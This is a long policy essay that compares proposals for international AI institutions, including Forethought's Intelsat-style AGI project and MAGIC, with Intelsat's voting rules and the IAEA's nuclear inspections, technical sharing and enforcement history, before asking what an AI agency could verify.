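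Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they contributed. The United States had about 60%, based on estimates of international telephone traffic, which was enough to win ordinary votes alone. On 14 important matters, such as budgets and the type of satellite, the winning side needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, which prevented Europe from blocking them forever. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% in total, which kept the United States above half.

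The agreement required a conference on permanent terms, which were meant to take effect by January 1, 1970. Negotiations ran over, and the interim terms stayed in force until the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) replaced them on February 12, 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system, handed management to Intelsat by 1979. Members' shares now depended on how much they used the satellites, and everyone paid the same rate for the same type of service. Some countries had wanted a larger change. In Intelsat's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), Kuwait's delegates complained that if investment depended on use, fewer than ten countries would control more than two-thirds of the shares.

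The United States did give up its majority, though three years late. But it had expected its technological lead to shrink, and it had promised better terms later in return for control at the start. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its lead in AI is growing. In an intelligence explosion the lead would grow very fast, so a promise to renegotiate would be least reliable in the situation MacAskill and Hadshar are planning for.

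### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a detailed proposal for a project modelled on Intelsat. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. Members would need the project's permission to train very large models elsewhere. The first treaty would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came sooner.

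Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which the United States would own 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train very large models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies, though companies would get no votes. The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI must obey and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The series describes the limited role for other countries as the core of the idea, because this limit makes the plan easier for the United States to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

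The two-thirds rule may protect the other members less than it appears to. If companies bought all of the 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes (67.5%), enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The other countries would then depend on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree, but the proposal's draft treaty doesn't include that rule.

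Physical safeguards might protect them better. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. But running a model requires unlocking its weights, and the other half of the computing power would be in the United States. The proposal's author suspects that the United States would not accept the kill switches. The author has also become more hesitant about any international AGI project, partly because a software-only intelligence explosion now seems likely to be more muted.

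### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter arrangement in which a single, highly secure institution would do all advanced AI research. Its members would ban training runs everywhere else above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ computing operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ in Forethought's draft treaty. Cloud computing companies would enforce the ban, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still develop narrow systems, such as those that analyse medical images.

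Forethought's project would try to get far enough ahead of its competitors that it could slow down at dangerous moments. MAGIC would begin by trying to build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones, and would stop if it failed. Its first products would probably be scientific breakthroughs, which it could share with all its members at little or no extra cost because knowledge is nonrival. Every country could join, and the United States and China might lead it together.

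Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether a ban is politically feasible. They acknowledge that a limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing power, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. Openness to all countries also conflicts with security, so they propose letting many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most sensitive research.

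The design is mainly a defence against AI that escapes human control. If MAGIC built AI that obeyed people, somebody would have to decide whose instructions it followed, and the proposal contains no voting rule for this. A laboratory with a worldwide legal monopoly on advanced AI would also be well placed to become the government that MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

### Countries left outside

A government that expected to lose its independence to an AGI project might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Under Forethought's proposal, countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a share of the profits. The project would divide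 half of their 10% stake equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, one with 20 million people would own about 0.04% of the project. Countries that did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

The assurances about sovereignty are harder to believe than the offer of benefits, because once the project had an overwhelming advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking them. A rival that foresaw this would be most tempted to attack while it still could. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that might persuade the United States to accept partners, but countries left out of the partnership could make the same threats.

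Most of humanity would also have no vote, since the nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people. Forethought calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. The project's members would decide which outside countries were in good standing, so a country could lose its share of the profits without having a vote on the decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead encourage people around the world to buy shares in AGI companies, which would spread ownership mainly among those who could afford it.

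## How the IAEA inspects and how it shares

Forethought's AGI project would offer outside countries some of the technology in exchange for not building the dangerous version themselves. Governments have had a similar arrangement for nuclear energy for more than half a century, and the IAEA handles both the inspections and the sharing.

### The bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, to hand over some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would guard it and supply it to countries that needed electricity, medical treatments or better crops. Stored material could not go into weapons, so the scheme would also slow the arms race a little. Eisenhower pointed out that countries could begin with small amounts,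 without first agreeing on the worldwide inspections that had divided them over the Baruch Plan.

The Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, took effect on July 29, 1957. It directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The second task covered only help that the agency gave or supervised, so a country that built a reactor by itself did not have to let anyone inspect it.

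The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed most of that gap. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

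Many countries were probably attracted more by their neighbours' restraint than by the technology. A government that would feel safer if nobody in its region had the bomb may still want one if it suspects the country next door of building one. AI developers who would slow down if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same are in a similar position. Inspection gives countries some assurance about their neighbours. This assurance is a public good because once inspectors have established that a country's uranium is where it should be, every other country can rely on the result, including those that paid nothing for the inspection.

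Exporters gave countries another reason to accept inspection. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA can inspect all its nuclear material. Their refusal works like the penalty in Nordhaus's climate club. The suppliers exempted India in 2008, which showed that they can waive the penalty for a large country.

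### Declaring and counting the material

A country that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares its nuclear facilities, describes the design of each, and reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one other location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors check each building against its declared design, looking for things like a pipe that could carry material away without passing a measuring point.

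Countries once had to describe a new plant only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires them to tell the agency as soon as they decide to build. Iran stopped following this rule in 2021. The agency says Iran is the only country not following it among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The accounts work much like a shop's stocktaking. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a period:

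MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,046 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg. That uranium might be stuck in the pipes, somebody might have stolen it, or the measurements might be slightly wrong. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a shortfall of 4 kg or more will turn up by chance about 2% of the time. Among 100 such plants with no uranium missing, about two would therefore look suspicious every year.

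IAEA inspectors look hardest for losses of at least a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion) in highly enriched uranium. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

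Accounts alone cannot meet these goals at the largest plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore also watches the material between measurements. Inspectors put seals on containers and doors, and cameras record anyone who moves a container. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. If the seals and recordings lapse for long enough, the agency loses what it calls "continuity of knowledge" and may have to start the count again.

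Inspectors also visit facilities to check the records, count items and measure radiation. They wipe surfaces with cloths, because a speck of uranium too small to see can reveal its level of enrichment. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

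### Looking for what a country has not declared

These inspections check the material a country has reported, so a country that wanted a bomb could leave that material alone and build a second, secret supply. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with this. A country that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

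Each country decides whether to accept the protocol. At the end of 2025 it was in force in 138 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual safeguards statement. For 75 of the 138, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 63, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material. It reached the same narrower conclusion for 32 countries without the protocol.

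The agency could not draw a conclusion about 11 countries that still use an old version of the rules for states with little or no nuclear material. That version excuses them from most reporting and inspection. None of the 11 is likely to be building a bomb, but the agency still cannot make them accept the Board's 2005 revision.

### The Board and the Security Council

If inspectors find a breach, the case goes to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. Each year the outgoing Board names 13 of them, mainly countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. A conference of all the agency's members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto.

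Under the Statute, the Board "shall" then report the country to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials the agency has supplied, and suspend the country's membership rights. Anything stronger depends on the Security Council, which can order economic sanctions or authorise force. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that a binding Council decision takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Each of the five permanent members can therefore protect an ally from punishment, and these five are also the countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

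### Money and staff

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists 180 member countries and a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Members must pay their shares of this budget. Verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating part. El Balad reports that the agency inspects more than 1,400 places, so the verification budget comes to about €120,000 a year for each, including laboratory and headquarters costs. The agency employs a few hundred inspectors for the whole world.

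Members agreed to keep the budget at its 2025 level, forgoing a 3.8% increase for inflation, although the agency is safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material. It hopes to cover part of the gap with donations, including about €40 million for verification activities that the regular budget does not fund. Even some of the most sensitive inspections have relied on donations. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the extra monitoring linked to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from donations.

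Members do not always pay their compulsory dues either. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million for that year, more than a quarter of the total due. The agency, like the UN, can suspend the vote of a member that is far behind on its payments, but it cannot seize the money.

The agency divides the cost of safeguards among its members separately from the rest of its budget, and charges some of them less than the full rate. This helps explain why countries with little nuclear industry can accept a system that spends most of its effort in other countries.

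### What the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to do

The NPT does not require the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to give up their nuclear weapons by any date or to accept safeguards, and the IAEA does not count their warheads. All five have made "voluntary offers", under which the IAEA may inspect civilian facilities that they put on a list. They can later take material off the list. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for these countries, the agency concludes only that material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements permit. Japan's Atomic Energy Agency, JAEA, counts ten such facilities in the five countries in 2024.

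Checking every civilian reactor in the United States for signs of a bomb program would achieve little, because the country already has the bomb. The voluntary offers mainly answer a complaint from the 1960s, when countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspection would burden their nuclear industries but not those of their competitors. No similar measure answers the larger complaint, that the five have kept their weapons for more than half a century after promising to negotiate about them. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT, accept inspection only of particular facilities and materials, and North Korea accepts none, so the system's strictest controls apply to countries that do not have the bomb.

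### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began rushing to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the effort. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered the enrichment programme within months. The earlier failure to detect it led to the Additional Protocol, but inspectors had such broad access in Iraq only because it had lost a war.

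In North Korea the inspectors did much better. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. Chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times, so it might have had more plutonium than it declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

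A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for several years. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. It tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had caught the false declaration 14 years before the test, so the failure was in the response. By the time the Council imposed sanctions, it was trying to get North Korea to give up a weapon it already had.

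In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor that the IAEA knew nothing about. Syria let inspectors visit once, in 2008, after clearing the site. They found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, but the Security Council took no action.

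Cooperation improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2026, when the case was almost 19 years old, the new government and the IAEA agreed on practical steps to settle the remaining questions, according to a report from the Syrian state news agency, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026).

### Iran

An exile group revealed a secret Iranian enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the great powers agreed. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left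 the deal in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limit of 3.67%, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

On May 31, 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that Iran had given no credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places. The agency judged that the three places had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22.

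The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Iran would still have had to enrich it further, to around 90%, for a typical weapon. Safeguards had not stopped Iran from coming close to being able to make bombs, but they had let other governments know almost exactly how close it was.

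That knowledge is now out of date. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It had relied partly on satellite images, which earlier in the year showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

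The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, after putting off the step three times. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. The Council met on October 27, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic.

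Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by late November the only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. In its November 13 report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and the agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site.

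Iran says that attacks have made safe access impossible. On November 29 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that, by the IAEA director's own account, nothing technical now prevents inspectors from going in. Both can be partly right. An accurate inventory would reassure other countries, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe identified this difficulty in the talks of 1946, and Iran has more reason than most countries to worry about it.

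### How much credit the agency deserves

These four countries are a sample biased against inspection, because people study the cases in which something went wrong. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspection must have contributed to this, since it makes a secret programme slower, more expensive and more likely to be discovered. But American security guarantees, pressure from allies and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one, and it is hard to separate the effects.

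The agency had a clearer success in South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then spent about two years reconstructing how much uranium the country had produced, and found nothing to contradict its account. The government was willing to open its records and let inspectors go where they asked. With this help, the agency can verify even the end of a weapons programme. Iraq after the war is the only case where it has done so against a government determined to keep it out.

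### From a uranium bank to technical cooperation

The agency Eisenhower proposed was meant to distribute uranium, and the IAEA's Statute still contains long provisions for receiving, storing and supplying it. The United States offered the new agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but few countries ever asked for any. In 1959, in one of its first deals, the agency arranged for Canada to supply Japan with three tonnes of natural uranium.

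Suppliers had little reason to go through the IAEA. The United States could win friends and customers by supplying reactors and fuel directly, and it signed dozens of such agreements in the 1950s. Uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than expected, so buyers did not need a uranium bank. Uranium is a private good, and once it had a working market, most of the agency's intended role in distribution disappeared.

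The agency now shares mainly equipment, training and advice. A government that wants help writes a short note describing each project. IAEA staff review the proposals and work out the details with the government, and the Board approves a programme for two years at a time. For 2026–27 the agency proposed 452 projects, according to AllMind. For 2028–29, members had to submit their notes by May 31, 2026, and the IAEA advised them to use their previous allocation as a guide to how much to request. That advice makes planning easier, but it also suggests a country's share depends partly on what it received before.

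The agency expects to have €129.1 million for this programme in 2026. Of this, €92.1 million is core project funding, which comes mostly from a voluntary fund, and €35 million is extra contributions for particular projects. The receiving countries pay the remaining €2 million towards their own projects. Most of the money goes to fields that have little to do with weapons.

| Field | Planned technical cooperation, 2026 | Share of total |
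|---|---|---|
| Human health | €35.2 million | 27% |
| Food and agriculture | €17.6 million | 14% |
| Radiochemistry and radiation technology | €14.1 million | 11% |
| Radiation and transport safety | €11.8 million | 9% |
| Nuclear power | €6.9 million | 5% |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and waste management | €3.1 million | 2% |
| Everything else | €40.4 million | 31% |

Health projects include cancer treatment, which is hard to get in many poor countries. Under its Rays of Hope programme, the agency has delivered mammography machines in Latin America, and the IAEA (2025) reports that it supported the training of 80 radiation medicine professionals in one year. Such training can make a large difference to a country with only a handful of these specialists. But about 150 countries and territories receive help, so the whole programme comes to less than €1 million each, on average, while a single radiotherapy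 centre can cost several times that.

The agency sets a target for the voluntary fund, which was €96 million in 2024, and suggests a share for each member. Of the 177 members that year, the IAEA counted 111 that paid their full share or more, 16 that paid part and 50 that paid nothing. Pure free riding would have produced a much worse result. Still, a member can refuse to pay for sharing without breaking any rule, while it is legally obliged to contribute to inspection.

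Developing countries have long objected to this difference. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards, leaving technical cooperation dependent on donations. Verification gets 39% of that budget, which is by far the largest share but less than half. The mission is largely right about donations, since the regular budget pays €31.1 million to manage technical cooperation but the projects depend mostly on voluntary money.

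Countries that pay more can argue that inspection protects everyone, while a machine for treating cancer benefits only the country that receives it. This distinction makes economic sense, but countries that gave up the right to build a bomb may see shared technology as something they were promised in return, rather than as charity.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Eisenhower's bank came back in a smaller form after 2000. A country with nuclear power plants may want its own enrichment plant in case foreign suppliers cut it off for political reasons. But the same plant can enrich uranium for weapons. If the country could count on an emergency fuel supply, it would have less reason to build an enrichment plant.

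In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, used money from the investor Warren Buffett to offer $50 million for an IAEA fuel bank if governments added $100 million. The United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed that amount. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in 2010, and it opened in 2017 at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The uranium arrived in late 2019. The $150 million covered buying the uranium and running the bank for at least 20 years.

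The bank can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power plants but not for bombs. This is enough to fully load one large reactor. AllMind reports 416 reactors operating worldwide. A country can buy from the bank only if politics or another exceptional event has interrupted its supply and the market cannot replace it. The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved compliance case, and it must pay the market price in advance.

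No country is known to have drawn on the bank. That doesn't necessarily make it a failure, because it is meant for emergencies. But nobody can name a country that gave up an enrichment plant because of it, and Iran kept enriching after it opened. Brazil, Argentina and others have also defended their right to enrich uranium. An emergency supply that comes with conditions is a poor substitute for an enrichment plant if a government wants independence from foreign suppliers or the option of making a bomb one day.

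The bank was much easier to set up than inspection because it did not need everyone to take part. One donor and a few governments paid for all of it, as happens with best-shot goods.

### Whether sharing helped countries build bombs

Sharing can undermine inspection if it teaches people skills that they later use to make weapons. For example, an engineer who learns to handle radioactive material at a research reactor gains skills that are useful for separating plutonium. India's first nuclear test showed that shared equipment could be misused too.

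The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in a 2009 article, *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received more nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. The danger was greatest when a country that had received help later faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argued that help makes a bomb seem cheaper and more achievable, so leaders are more tempted to pursue one when they feel unsafe.

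Most of these agreements did not involve the IAEA. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the agency's own programme. They separated nuclear fuel cycle projects (uranium mining, enrichment, reactor fuel and reprocessing) from those in fields such as medicine. Help with the fuel cycle was a statistically significant and substantial predictor of which countries had sought nuclear weapons since 1972.

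It is hard to tell which way the causation runs. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, so its own plans, rather than the help, may explain why it looks more dangerous in the data. Both studies tried to correct for this by accounting for factors such as a country's wealth, rivalries and alliances, but they could not directly observe what leaders secretly wanted.

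Weapons programmes are also very rare. Only ten countries have ever built a nuclear bomb, so a few cases can strongly affect the results. A large relative effect may also be a small absolute one. For example, a country's chance of starting a programme might be 0.2% a year without help and 0.6% with it. Over 30 years, though, the chance would be about 6% without help and 17% with it, and even one more nuclear power might be too many.

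Later research gave reasons for caution. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many of the factors that scholars had used to explain the spread of nuclear weapons and found that few reliably explained or predicted it. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller agreed that these programmes increase technical ability, but argued that they also attract attention from foreign intelligence services, and that countries dependent on imported fuel and reactors have more to lose from sanctions.

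Matthew Kroenig's work suggests that the type of help matters most. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if others had given them especially sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or help building enrichment and reprocessing plants. This fits fairly well with Brown and Kaplow's result. A project to treat tumours carries much less risk than one to process uranium, and the agency now plans to spend more than ten times as much on health as on the fuel cycle and waste.

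We also cannot tell from these studies how many more countries would have sought weapons if the NPT had offered them nothing. Some might have refused to join, which would have left them without help or inspections. The evidence supports restricting help with the fuel cycle much more strongly than it supports ending all nuclear assistance.

### What the agency can make a state do

Almost all of the agency's powers come from promises a country has made to it. A government chooses whether to join the NPT and, separately, whether to accept the Additional Protocol. Once it has signed a safeguards agreement, it has a legal duty to let inspectors in. The IAEA told Iran that it could not suspend this duty under any circumstances, but Iran suspended it anyway. A country can also leave the NPT by giving three months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

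The agency's own penalties are weak. If it cut off technical cooperation, a typical country would lose less than €1 million a year in assistance, which is trivial compared with the cost of a weapons programme. Its reports matter more, because they give other governments a reason to act. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council agreed on sanctions against Iran. The Board followed the same procedure for the 2026 referral, but nobody expected the Council to agree on sanctions, because Russia and China had changed their position.

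The agency has even less power over distribution. It can turn down a project or decide which hospital gets a machine, but it cannot order a company to sell a reactor or a rich country to pay for a clinic. Parties to the NPT promise the "fullest possible" exchange of nuclear technology, but each supplier decides how much it can share.

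## An AI agency as inspector and standard-setter

The IAEA can count a country's uranium because the country has promised to let the agency's inspectors in. Anyone who proposes a similar agency for AI has to say what it would count and why the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, would agree to it.

### From an advisory body to the Call for Control

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed a mainly advisory international organisation where governments and experts could discuss AI policy and work towards common standards.

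In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced projects. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test it against safety standards and restrict how the company used it. They wanted the agency to deal with catastrophic risks and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. That division fits Alesina and Spolaore's reasoning, because countries disagree far more about speech than about avoiding catastrophe.

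Guterres supported the idea the next month but pointed out that only the UN's member states could create such an agency. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and parties were too varied and relations between the great powers too poor. Many people expected several overlapping bodies instead.

The most useful early survey of this work is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which lists eight jobs that international bodies might do. Four involve research and technology, including safety research and access to AI. The other four are setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. The paper would assign the last four to an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would start with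 standards and might monitor compliance later.

In 2023 hardly anyone was doing these four jobs internationally. Standards organisations had begun to write guidelines, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Ho and colleagues name no international body that monitored compliance. They thought countries needed monitoring when one of them might gain an advantage over its rivals by cutting corners, but not when they only wanted compatible regulations.

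National leaders took up the idea again on September 21, 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text on the Finnish president's website lists 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. They ask companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

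Agreeing to explore an institution commits nobody to very much. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed a call for an AI agency, apparently the same Call, by the end of October.

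France moved closer in November, when it published a declaration that cites the Call among earlier efforts. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Dutch government, one of the Call's original signatories, posted the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

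The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. If the United States and China stayed out of an agency, it would cover at most a tenth of that capacity.

### What the agency would count

The agency could count chips, measure the computing power developers use, or assess what their models can do, but none of these is as convenient to monitor as uranium.

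| | Uranium and plutonium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Weight and enrichment | Chips, computing operations or test results |
| How much is dangerous | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No agreed amount, and the amount needed keeps falling |
| Signs of a secret site | Radiation and stray particles | Electricity use, heat and chip purchases |
| Making a second copy | Takes as much material again | Takes a file transfer |
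| Who needs inspecting most | Countries without the bomb | Countries that lead in AI |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium. Continuations, a personal blog, proposes accounting for processors and memory much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, and notes that the supply chains for advanced chips have only a few chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. An inspector could take a country's opening stock, add deliveries, subtract exports and scrapped chips, and compare the result with what is in the data centres. In one respect this would be easier than with uranium, because measurement error couldn't explain missing chips. Inspectors can count chips individually, and each chip can carry a serial number.

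An AI agency would have to find the millions of chips that manufacturers sold before any international register existed. Chemical traces in North Korea revealed plutonium production from earlier years, but moving a chip to another building leaves no such traces.

Chips also reveal little about what their owner is doing. Inspectors can tell from a speck of uranium whether a plant was making reactor fuel or bomb material, but the same chips can be used to forecast the weather, recommend videos or train a dangerous model.

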